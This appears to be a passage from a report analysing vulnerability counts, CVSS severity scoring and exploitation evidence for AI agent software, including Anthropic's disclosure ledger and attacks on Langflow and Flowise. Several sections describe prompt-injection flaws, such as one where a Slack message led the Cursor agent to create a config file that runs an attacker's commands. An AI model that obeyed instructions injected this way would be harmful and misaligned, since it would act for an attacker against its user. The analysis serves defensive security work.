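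In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* calls these candidates "issues" in more than 1,000 projects. Outside security firms then reproduce a candidate, judge whether it is real and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic describes this human review as the slowest step. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects to their maintainers (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

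The ledger that Anthropic published that day had 1,611 entries, slightly more than the number reported, because it also lists findings the company plans to report. At first, an entry contains little more than a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Readers cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, they can recalculate the hash to check that the company has not altered those details.

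VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 126 published CVEs by mid-2026. VulnCheck complained that Anthropic's ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, even though more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline. Anthropic expanded the ledger at the end of the summer, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 2,736 entries in early September.

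| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Ledger entries | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,611 | Not in the ledger |
| Mid-year | 23,019 | 1,611 | 126 (VulnCheck) |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 82 (in the main ledger) |
| 2–9 November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 230 (Anthropic), 442 (VulnCheck) |

The two November figures for CVEs measure different things. Anthropic counts CVE numbers issued for findings in its ledger, including some that are not yet public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts public CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's records. These can include work by Anthropic's researchers outside the ledger. VulnCheck had drawn this distinction in April, when it found that of 75 CVEs mentioning Anthropic, only 40 credited the company's researchers and just one explicitly named Glasswing.

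The ledger had only 230 CVEs, so at least 212 of the 442 must come from outside it, and it would be wrong to say that 37,966 candidates led to 442 CVEs. The increase from 126 to 442 is also hard to interpret, because VulnCheck presented the 126 as CVEs from Glasswing's findings and the 442 as all CVEs attributable to Anthropic.

One finding can have both a CVE number and a GHSA, or two CVE numbers, so the 733 identifiers Anthropic reports (230 CVE numbers and 503 GHSAs) are not a count of findings. For example, one finding in the FreeBSD operating system combined a terminal-handling fault with a memory-management fault to give an ordinary user more control of the machine. The ledger lists two CVEs for it, which is consistent with the rule on independently fixable flaws.

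### Disagreements about the ledger

VulnCheck argued in November that Glasswing was burdening maintainers and achieving little. Its main evidence was that the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated this as the number of vulnerabilities fixed. But Anthropic's dashboard summary listed 629 patched vulnerabilities on 2 November, almost three times as many.

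Both numbers come from Anthropic, which does not explain the difference. Its policy has been to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so fixes may appear in the ledger later than in the summary. Garrity found a similar gap in September, with 421 patched findings in the summary and 202 in the ledger. He also counted 70 CVE numbers in Anthropic's separate CVE list and 82 in the main ledger. These mismatches are a fair criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping, but they do not show that the lower figure is correct.

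Some of the other numbers are more consistent than VulnCheck implies. The 7,349 ledger entries include 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. That leaves 5,276, which is 189 more than the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Findings still waiting to be reported would roughly account for the difference, since Garrity counted 191 of them in September.

VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were true positives. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, of which they confirmed 6,009. It does not describe all 37,966 candidates, or the 3,225 that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers without this review. Anthropic says it counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The rate therefore shows that few of the reviewed findings were false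 alarms, but not how many were new vulnerabilities that deserved a CVE number.

Maintainers can be much stricter. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three were false alarms, and the other was an ordinary bug. Five findings from one project are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show how a finding can be in Anthropic's count and not in the CVE catalogue without anyone hiding it.

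Other flaws are missing from the count because they were reported late. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Any CVE record for such a flaw may credit someone else, in which case VulnCheck's search would miss it.

Part of the gap will close with time. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what its models can find. On 16 November it shortened the period it allows before publishing details from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). More findings should therefore become public over the following months, even if the models find no more than before.

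### A pilot for AI companies, and CISA's framework

The CVE Program has been testing a way for AI companies to assign CVE identifiers to flaws their models find. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for an initial six months, after which the Program will decide whether to continue, change or end it. Participants need reproducible evidence and a human check for every flaw. They should also look for duplicates and, where feasible, propose a fix.

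Under the pilot, an AI company may not assign a CVE number to a flaw if the supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier's security policy names another CNA, the company has to work with that one first. Any other supplier can choose a CNA, but if no CNA has assigned a number and published a record after 72 hours, the AI company can do so itself. So a maintainer who preferred to publish only a GHSA, as OpenClaw's did, could not keep the flaw out of the catalogue for long.

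The effect on the totals could be large. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, compared with 230 CVE numbers assigned. If a participant in a similar position numbered even half of its confirmed findings, it would add thousands of records without any change in the software. Two conditions would limit the increase. Participants must not assign a number if an attack would require an unsupported or unrealistic installation, and they should not assign new numbers to duplicates of known flaws. Under the ordinary rules, by contrast, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a number.

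The programme's board members were still discussing these matters in August. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record their view that the pilot operates within the existing rules. They also agreed to set up a small group that would examine remits, duplicate findings and who should get credit, then report back on whether the pilot needed adjusting.

CISA published a broader plan for the catalogue on 22 September. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a four-part framework covering how the programme makes decisions, who takes part, how well its systems work and what the records contain. Possible measures include the number and diversity of active CNAs, the share of records that meet set standards, and how often CNAs have to correct published records. The last measure would pick up mistakes such as the repeated OpenClaw title.

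CISA set no targets or deadlines for any of the measures. The ones Mascellino lists concern the programme and its existing records, so better scores on all of them would not show how many flaws companies had fixed without telling anyone.

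## Why severity scores are hard to compare

Most CVE records come with a severity score, so people who count flaws usually also report how many are critical. Zealynx's index has a score for 10 of its 16 rows, and He and colleagues rated 87.5% of their 24 MCP flaws critical or high. But different people calculate these scores, using different information and different versions of the scoring rules.

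### What a CVSS score measures

FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, divides a score into three parts. The base score measures how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much direct damage that would cause. The temporal score adjusts the base score for things that change, such as whether working attack code or a fix is available. The environmental score adjusts it for one organisation's own systems. FIRST recommends using all three, but usually only the base score is published.

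Scorers set base scores for a "reasonable worst case", assuming that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's weaknesses in detail. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, they assume the software is configured that way, however rare that is.

The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk." As FIRST defines it, CVSS excludes the number of customers, the money lost in a breach and any threat to life or property. The flaw in mcp-remote would have the same base score if ten people had downloaded the package instead of more than 437,000. It also has the same score on a student's laptop as on a bank's, unless the bank works out its own environmental score.

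A base score also leaves out the likelihood of an attack. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will attack a given flaw in the next 30 days. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6514 mcp-remote* (2025) gave an EPSS estimate of 0.3% for the mcp-remote flaw, about average for a CVE. By June 2026 the estimate was 47%, according to CVELogic, which reported a rise of 35 percentage points in one day. The base score stayed at 9.6 throughout. Such a sudden jump in the EPSS estimate may reflect new data rather than a wave of attacks.

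### Calculating the score for mcp-remote

Scorers using CVSS 3.1 choose a value for each of eight metrics. Seven of these values correspond to numbers used in a formula, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies. JFrog published the values it chose for mcp-remote alongside the score.

| Metric | JFrog's choice | Number | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 | Adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
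| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | Low 0.68, high 0.5 (0.62 and 0.27 if scope is unchanged) |
| User interaction (UI) | Required | 0.62 | None 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | – | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High for all three | 0.56 each | Low 0.22, none 0 |

The three impact metrics combine into an impact sub-score (ISS):

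ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The formula for impact depends on scope:

- Scope unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The other four metrics give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope has changed. The result cannot exceed 10, and the scorer rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the base score is zero.

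For mcp-remote, the ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915, which gives an impact of 6.05. The exploitability is 2.84. Their sum times 1.08 is 9.59, which rounds up to 9.6, in the critical band.

If JFrog had chosen "unchanged" for scope, the impact would have been 5.87 and the score 8.8, which is high rather than critical. A security authority, such as an operating system or a sandbox, controls what a program can access. Scope changes when a flaw lets an attacker affect something under a different authority from the one that controls the flawed program. JFrog presumably chose "changed" because a flaw in a small connecting program could give an attacker control of the whole computer. But mcp-remote runs with the user's own permissions, so another scorer could argue that the attacker crosses no boundary that the operating system enforces.

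A temporal score would also put the flaw below 9.0. Multiplying 9.6 by 0.94 for proof-of-concept code and 0.95 for an official fix gives 8.6 after rounding up. If JFrog's attack code counts as "functional" instead, the result is 8.9.

The boundary between high and critical, at 9.0, is approximate. FIRST's experts designed the formula by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity groups and adjusting the numbers until the formula roughly reproduced their judgements. They accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metrics they considered high can score as much as 9.3.

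### Flaws with several scores

CVE-2025-54135, one of the Cursor flaws in Zealynx's index, shows how far two scorers can diverge on the same facts. Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited certain settings files, but not before it created them. If the file listing a user's MCP servers did not exist yet, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create one that ran the attacker's commands. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* reports that the hidden instructions could arrive in a Slack message that the agent read through an MCP server.

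In MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official record, GitHub rated the attack complexity high, the privileges required low and the scope changed, which gives a score of 8.5. The NVD chose low complexity, no privileges and unchanged scope, which gives the score of 9.8 reported in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025). Changing only the complexity in GitHub's rating to low would raise its score to 9.9. The NVD's choice of unchanged scope lowers its score, which partly hides the effect of the disagreement about complexity.

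GitHub's record gives a score of 8.6, although the formula produces 8.5 from the record's metrics. Aim Security, which found the flaw, had already announced a score of 8.6. Intruder's page gives 8.5 in its heading and 9.8 further down.

The scores for CVE-2025-53109, the symbolic-link flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem server, differ for other reasons. GitHub gave it 7.3 under CVSS 4.0, while Beber of Cymulate, who found the flaw, gave it 8.4. The NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* lists no score from NIST. Zealynx nonetheless attributes the 7.3 to the NVD, so readers could mistake GitHub's rating for a separate score from a government agency.

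Another entry for this flaw, Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53109 @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem* (2025), labels it high, but the CVSS 3.1 metrics it lists give a base score of 4.2, which is medium. The temporal metrics on the same line lower the score to 3.7, which is low.

| Flaw | Software | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | NVD 9.8; GitHub 8.6; finder 8.6 |
| CVE-2025-53109 | Filesystem server | Finder 8.4; GitHub 7.3 (version 4.0); Fluid Attacks' version 3.1 metrics 4.2 |
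| CVE-2025-54131 (apparently) | Cursor | NVD 8.8; GitHub 6.4; VulDB 4.7 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | mcp-server-git | Intruder 9.1; He and colleagues' references 7.1 (version 3) and 6.3 (version 4.0) |

The third row's score of 4.7 comes from VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that does not publish the metrics behind it. The entry seems to match the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2025-54131*, which an attacker can trigger in combination with prompt injection. The flaw in the last row is rated critical, high or medium, depending on which score the reader finds.

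### How often two scorers agree

These flaws stand out because their scores differ, so they can't show how common disagreement is. The NVD's audits of CNAs give a better idea. According to the NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, an NVD analyst chooses the metrics from the flaw's description and public links, and a second, usually more experienced analyst checks them. Software then compares their choices with the CNA's on eight metrics for each of the last 40 flaws that the CNA scored or updated, making 320 comparisons.

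In October 2025, GitHub and the NVD agreed on 240 (75%) of the 320 metric values they had each assigned to 40 flaws, according to the NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025). They agreed on all eight metrics for only one flaw. They disagreed about scope for 14 flaws. GitHub rated the scope as changed and the NVD rated it as unchanged for eight of these, and the reverse was true for the other six.

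GitHub gave one of the 14, CVE-2025-59334, the same values on all eight metrics as JFrog gave mcp-remote. The NVD's analysts agreed with seven of GitHub's values but found no evidence that the flaw crossed a security boundary, so they marked its scope as unchanged. That lowered the score from 9.6 to 8.8.

Applying the formula to both sets of metrics shows what the disagreements do to the scores. The average difference is about 1.2 points, and 20 of the 40 flaws fall into different severity bands. The totals conceal most of this:

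| Severity | GitHub's metrics | NVD's metrics | Same flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Critical or high | 20 | 21 | 15 |

The two sources gave almost the same share of severe flaws, but someone using them to decide which five or six flaws to fix first would have got quite different lists.

Some of the disagreement comes from missing information rather than judgement. The NVD's analysts worked from public information, and for two of the flaws they assumed a network attack because they lacked details. When a vendor gives no details, the NVD's policy is to assume the worst and assign 10.0. GitHub may have known more about some of the flaws. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because three of the eight metrics have only two possible values and another four have only three.

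The 40 flaws are recent records from one CNA rather than a random sample, and they come from many kinds of software. Agreement also varied between NVD audits, from 68.1% in August 2025 to 78.1% in June 2026 (*CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc*, 2026). The increase could come from a different mix of flaws, so it does not show that scorers have become more consistent.

### CVSS 4.0

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in 2023, with 11 base metrics instead of eight. It replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. JFrog had to decide whether the mcp-remote flaw crossed a boundary, but a scorer using version 4.0 rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for mcp-remote and once for whatever else the attacker can reach. Scorers can still disagree about where one system ends and the next begins, but a single yes-or-no choice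 no longer changes the whole formula.

Another new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must already exist on the target for an attack to work. User interaction now has three values, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists as none, passive and active. The metrics for things that change over time are now called threat metrics. If nobody fills them in, the score is calculated for the most severe case, according to FIRST's version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

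FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also describes supplemental metrics, including whether attackers can automate the attack and the value of the resources they would gain. These cover some of what version 3.1 left out, but they do not affect the score. Two flaws with very different supplemental metrics can therefore both score 7.3.

Scores from CVSS versions 3 and 4.0 are not interchangeable, and no constant converts one into the other. In the references of He and colleagues, two flaws in mcp-server-git fall from 8.1 and 7.1 under version 3 to 6.4 and 6.3 under version 4.0, which moves both from high to medium. With Fluid Attacks' two sets of metrics, the Filesystem flaw moves the other way, from medium to high. Some of these differences may arise because different people chose the metrics.

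GitHub's version 4.0 metrics for the Filesystem flaw are puzzling. They show no loss of confidentiality or integrity in the server, a total loss of its availability, and a serious loss of all three in other systems. The last part makes sense if the user's other files count as another system, but a flaw that exposes files would not normally stop the server working. The NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* shows that GitHub used the same metrics for the second Filesystem flaw. Beber also gave that flaw 7.3, but rated the symbolic-link flaw more severe because it could let an attacker run code.

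### NIST's change of policy

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to score every CVE in the NVD itself, even when the CNA had already supplied a score. Under the policy it announced on 15 April, it no longer routinely adds a second score. NIST described the second scores as duplicated effort at a time when submissions were rising quickly. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

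The same announcement limited full analysis to priority flaws, such as those on CISA's KEV list. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) reports that NIST will continue to score these. But in NIST's own text, the rule about flaws that a CNA has already scored makes no exception for priority flaws, so some of them may also have only the CNA's score.

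NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large potential impact. Anyone can e-mail NIST to request analysis of a low-priority flaw or the addition of a NIST score, and it will respond as resources allow. NIST now re-analyses a modified record only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis, so an old NIST score may remain after minor corrections to a record.

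The policy makes it risky to compare severity before and after April 2026. The Cursor flaw has a 9.8 from the NVD because NIST's analysts reviewed it under the old system. An identical flaw published in May 2026 might have only GitHub's 8.6. A chart built from whatever score the NVD displays could show fewer critical flaws after April even if the software had not improved. It could also show more, because in the October 2025 audit the NVD's metrics put eight of the 40 flaws in a lower severity band than GitHub's did and 12 in a higher one.

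The average of NIST's own scores could shift too, because the flaws it still analyses are a selected group that includes those on the KEV list, which may be more severe than most. Using CNAs' scores for the whole period avoids this problem, but the results then depend more on how each CNA scores flaws. VulnCheck had assigned 91% of OpenClaw's CVE records by May, and the CNA that assigns a CVE number usually supplies the score, so OpenClaw's severity figures may depend mainly on VulnCheck's scoring.

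The break in the data also doesn't fall on a single date. NIST had been falling behind since early 2024, so many older flaws, including the one in mcp-remote, never received a second score. A careful comparison would use only flaws scored by the same organisation under the same version of CVSS.

### The 87.5% figure

Of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' dataset, 14 are critical, seven high, two medium and one low, so 87.5% are critical or high. He and colleagues call this share high compared with software in general, but they give no figure for comparison. They advise caution because the dataset is small and contains only disclosed flaws.

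The paper suggests that flaws in MCP servers are severe because the servers often have access to files, databases and other services. This is plausible, since anyone who takes over such a server gains its access. If so, flaws in servers should be more severe on average than those in clients and development kits. But only 11 of the 24 flaws are in servers, and the paper does not compare their severity with that of the other 13.

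The way flaws are found and reported could produce a high share of severe scores even without any special access. Researchers look for flaws that let them run commands, because those attract attention, and maintainers may fix a minor flaw without asking for a CVE number. The worst-case assumptions in CVSS push scores up further, especially for software development kits, where a scorer has to imagine how other developers might use the code.

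The sample is also small. Even if the 24 flaws were a random sample of all MCP flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the share rated severe would run from about 69% to 96%. Because the flaws were not randomly selected, the figure shows that most of the MCP flaws in this dataset received severe ratings, but it doesn't establish that most flaws in MCP software are severe.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. He et al. call two of the mcp-server-git flaws critical, but their references give CVSS version 3 scores of 8.1 and 7.1, which are high. Correcting these labels would reduce the number of critical flaws from 14 to 12 and leave the combined share of critical and high flaws at 87.5%. With the version 4.0 scores from the same references, both flaws would be medium and the combined share would be 79%.

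### Why averages mislead

Averaging the scores would not solve these problems. The CVSS formula is designed to rank combinations of metrics by severity, so a flaw that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Averaging treats the scores as if they were measurements like length or weight. For the Cursor flaw in the table above, VulDB averages scores of 4.7, 6.4 and 8.8 into a "meta" score of 6.6. This medium rating hides the fact that one of the three scorers rated the flaw high.

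A project's average severity score can fall when it discloses more flaws. Suppose a project has disclosed one flaw, with a score of 9.8. If it then discloses four minor flaws that score 4.0 each, its average falls to about 5.2, although the worst flaw is as dangerous as before. If it fixed the minor flaws without disclosing them, its average would stay at 9.8 and the project would look less secure.

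The ten numerical scores in Zealynx's index average about 9.2, but they come from different organisations, and at least one uses CVSS version 4.0. Five of the six rows without a number have no CVE record. These include the fake Postmark server and the Asana bug, the two cases that clearly affected a real service or its users. The average therefore covers only the kinds of problem that CVSS can score. It would be more useful to report the number of flaws in each severity band, with the scorer and version, and to list the unscored cases separately.

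### Scoring prompt injection

CVSS is hardest to apply to prompt injection, where an attack depends on how a model responds to text. FIRST defines attack complexity as low when an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. A model may follow a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next time, which suggests high complexity. But an attacker who can send the same message to a thousand agents may repeatedly succeed against some of them even if most ignore it, which suggests low complexity.

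When the NVD rated complexity as low in its audit of GitHub, it was usually because the analyst found no race condition, secret the attacker would need or interception of traffic. These are ordinary obstacles to attacks on software, but they don't include a model that sometimes refuses, so an analyst who followed this list would rate most prompt injections as low in complexity. That may be why the NVD and GitHub disagreed about the Cursor flaw, although neither published a reason.

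How to score user interaction is just as unclear. In the Slack example, nobody has to click a malicious link, but the user has to give the agent a task that leads it to read the message. FIRST's definition includes a "user-initiated process" that takes part in the attack, which could describe an agent carrying out a user's task. GitHub and the NVD both chose "none" for the Cursor flaw. If the NVD had chosen "required", its score would have been 8.8 instead of 9.8.

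The damage a vulnerability in an AI agent can cause depends mostly on what the user has connected to the agent. An agent that can only read a calendar exposes much less than one that can run commands and send e-mail. Base scores assume the reasonable worst case, so the vulnerability gets the same score in every installation, whatever the agent's permissions. Organisations can correct for this with environmental metrics, but their corrected scores do not appear in public counts.

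Counts based on severity scores leave out some prompt injections. The WhatsApp demonstration exploited the combination of two servers, so a scorer would first have to decide which product was vulnerable. Anthropic scored the flaw in its Claude Code Security Review at 9.4, but the flaw had no CVE number, so it would not appear in a count of critical CVEs.

FIRST's user guide for CVSS 4.0 includes a framework for adding metrics, which could be used to build a score for AI systems. The new metrics could cover how often an injected instruction succeeds, which tools the agent can use and whether a person has to approve its actions. It would be difficult to give any of these a single value in a public record, because the success rate can change whenever the developer updates the model, and users choose the tools and approval settings. Extra metrics would also give scorers more to disagree about,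 and GitHub and the NVD already differed on a quarter of their choices for ordinary software.

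## Evidence that flaws are used in attacks

Even a severity score of 9.8 does not show whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack. CISA and VulnCheck keep lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) to record which flaws have been used, but both lists depend on somebody noticing an attack, identifying the flaw used and reporting it.

### How attacks become known

VulnCheck runs real copies of vulnerable software on the internet as decoy servers and monitors them for attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so a break-in is easy to recognise. But these decoys reveal only attacks on the software they run, and only those in which the intruder connects to the server. They would never record an attack through the mcp-remote flaw, which requires the victim's program to connect to a malicious server. They would also miss most prompt injections, which need a working agent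 to read the attacker's text.

Incident responders investigate break-ins at organisations that hire them, and can sometimes tell from the logs how the intruder got in. Google owns one of these firms, Mandiant, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists Mandiant's investigations among its sources. This evidence comes from real victims, but only those that noticed something wrong and could pay for help. Software vendors also learn of attacks from their customers or their own logs, but can choose whether to confirm them in an advisory.

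VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. According to VulnCheck, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw, and six of them were first for 267 of the 495. Patchstack and Wordfence, which protect WordPress websites, were first for 90, and CISA was first for 19. None of the six specialises in MCP or AI agents.

The choice of observers affects the results. Content management systems, such as WordPress, made up a third of the 495. VulnCheck links a rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to Patchstack, Wordfence and another firm assigning many more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins. Attackers may have used similar flaws before then that couldn't be listed because they had no CVE numbers.

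### Why a KEV list is a lower bound

A flaw that attackers use stays off the lists if nobody sees the attack, investigators cannot identify the flaw, or the flaw has no CVE number. CISA (2023) describes its own, narrower list as covering CVEs that carry significant risk to the US federal government, whose civilian agencies must fix them by a set date. Attackers could exploit a flaw in a hobbyist's MCP server for months without the flaw meeting that description.

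During the half-year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck sells data about exploitation and benefits from showing that the free government list is incomplete, but its decoys recorded the attacks, so the gap is hard to dismiss. CISA may have left out some of the other 49 because they had no clear fix, which it requires for listing, or because federal agencies do not use the affected software.

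According to SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*, CISA supplements public reports with purchased threat intelligence, which includes detections on decoys. The agency adds a flaw to its list within 24 hours of receiving evidence from researchers, vendors or partners. SecurityWeek found no public reports of malicious use for some of the listed flaws, although CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited all of them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on CISA's word for those entries.

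A KEV count is a lower bound on the number of flaws that attackers have tried to use. It may exceed the number that have harmed someone, because it includes flaws seen only in failed attempts or attacks on decoys. It also doesn't measure how many people are attacked, since a flaw adds one to the count whether attackers try it once or a million times. Securelist, the security firm Kaspersky's research site, reported that the number of Windows users who encountered exploits fell to an 18-month low in the second quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose in the first half of that year.

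### VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026

The 495 KEVs were 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVEs grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of KEVs to CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio compares flaws added to the KEV list in a six-month period with flaws added to the CVE catalogue in the same period, and many are not the same flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) wrongly describes the 1.4% as the share of CVEs that end up exploited.

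| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | KEVs added, Jan–Jun 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited by the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

The 495 known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) equal 1.4% of the CVEs published in the half-year, which implies that about 35,000 CVEs came out. At least 148 of the KEVs, or 30%, concern CVEs that were more than a year old. If researchers publish twice as many CVEs this year, the ratio of KEVs to new CVEs falls immediately, even if attackers eventually use the same share of them. Only 191 of the KEVs, about 0.5% of 35,000, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of the CVE's publication.

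That 0.5% also underestimates the share of the new flaws that attackers will eventually use. By the end of June, a flaw published in January had been public for at least five months, but one published on 29 June had been public for only a day. VulnCheck therefore groups exploited flaws by the half-year in which their CVE records were published, and shades the parts of its chart where it expects the counts to grow. Of the 495, more than 60% took longer than a month to reach the list. If this half-year's CVEs follow the same timing, the 191 early cases would eventually become about 500.

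The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in KEV fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which VulnCheck presents as a sign that attackers are moving faster. Part of the fall may come from a large number of new CVEs. When more of the flaws available to attackers are new, the median drops even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each one.

Other measures of speed produce very different results. IT Brief New Zealand cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that in July put the mean time from disclosure to first attack at minus eight hours, which means the first attack came before disclosure on average. The project also found that more than 80% of exploited flaws were zero-days, which attackers used before they were publicly known. VulnCheck's closest equivalent is 23%, or 33% without CVEs more than a year old. The two sources must be tracking different sets of flaws. The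 mean is also a poor summary here, because a few flaws that attackers used in secret for years can pull it below zero.

AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 KEVs, and VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks using 10 of them. The products include OpenClaw, MCPJam Inspector and the model-running tool Ollama. Twenty-eight is a small number, but it shows that attacks on this kind of software have moved beyond demonstrations.

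### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows from ready-made blocks. It often holds passwords and access keys for the services it connects to, and many users put it directly on the internet. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists 12 Langflow flaws with evidence of exploitation up to August 2026. VulnCheck added 11 of them to its list that year.

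Six of the 12 flaws were missing from CISA's list. CISA added the other six between zero and 157 days after VulnCheck did, with a median of 17 days. One of the missing flaws has a CVE number from 2024 but reached VulnCheck's list only in August 2026. A count of exploited 2024 flaws made a year earlier would have treated it as unused.

Reiter and colleagues at VulnCheck describe two attackers in detail. The researchers put a Langflow decoy online on 12 May, and eight days later one of the attackers had control of it. The attacker used CVE-2026-5027, a flaw that let them place an uploaded file outside its intended folder and so run commands. Over the next ten days the attacker installed remote-control software and a program that searched for credentials. On 30 May that program ran for about 20 seconds and sent what it found to an outside server.

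Although VulnCheck owned the decoy server, it did not add CVE-2026-5027 to its KEV list until 8 June, 19 days after the break-in. Its staff examined the server that same day. In August the flaw was still not on CISA's list.

The other attacker, who wanted computing power, entered a decoy in April through CVE-2025-3248, which CISA had listed a year earlier, and by the end of May was using the decoy to mine cryptocurrency. On 10 June the attacker switched off the system's audit log. Two weeks later the attacker exploited another flaw, CVE-2026-0769, which CISA had not listed, and then began looking for other targets. On an ordinary company's server, an investigator might have found no record of this later exploit because the audit log was off.

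The Next Web merges these events into a single attack in which the intruders "chained two flaws", CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769. Reiter and colleagues report that different attackers used the flaws for different purposes.

VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded more than 15,000 successful uses of three Langflow flaws. Because these servers were set up to be attacked, the figure counts attempts rather than victims, and the records show what criminals want from Langflow but not what they have taken from companies. VulnCheck also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still online, so the same attackers probably reached some real ones. In September, The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reported further attacks.

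### Flowise

Flowise, a similar tool, had a flaw (CVE-2025-59528) in the part that connects to MCP servers. Users entered the connection settings as text. According to the project's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-3GCM-F6QX-FF7P* (2025), Flowise ran this text as JavaScript without checking it. An attacker could therefore enter code instead of settings, and Flowise would run it with all of its own permissions.

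GitHub published the advisory on 15 September 2025. OSV, an open vulnerability database, dates the CVE record to 22 September and gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 (*CVE-2025-59528*, 2025). Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw and, according to SecurityWeek, came out the same month.

VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first known attempts to exploit the flaw more than six months later, in April 2026. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon as saying that all of them came from one Starlink internet address. She also reported between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise installations on the public internet. That figure covers every installation VulnCheck could find, including any that had the fix, so it is an upper limit on exposed targets, not an estimate of victims.

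At the end of 2025, the KEV lists showed no known exploitation of the Flowise flaw, which had the highest possible severity score. Attackers may have ignored it until the following April, or they may have used it earlier on servers that nobody was watching. A decoy cannot show which happened. Zealynx's index dates its Flowise entry to September 2025, but the evidence supports that date only for the disclosure, not for an attack.

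### Flaws that AI found

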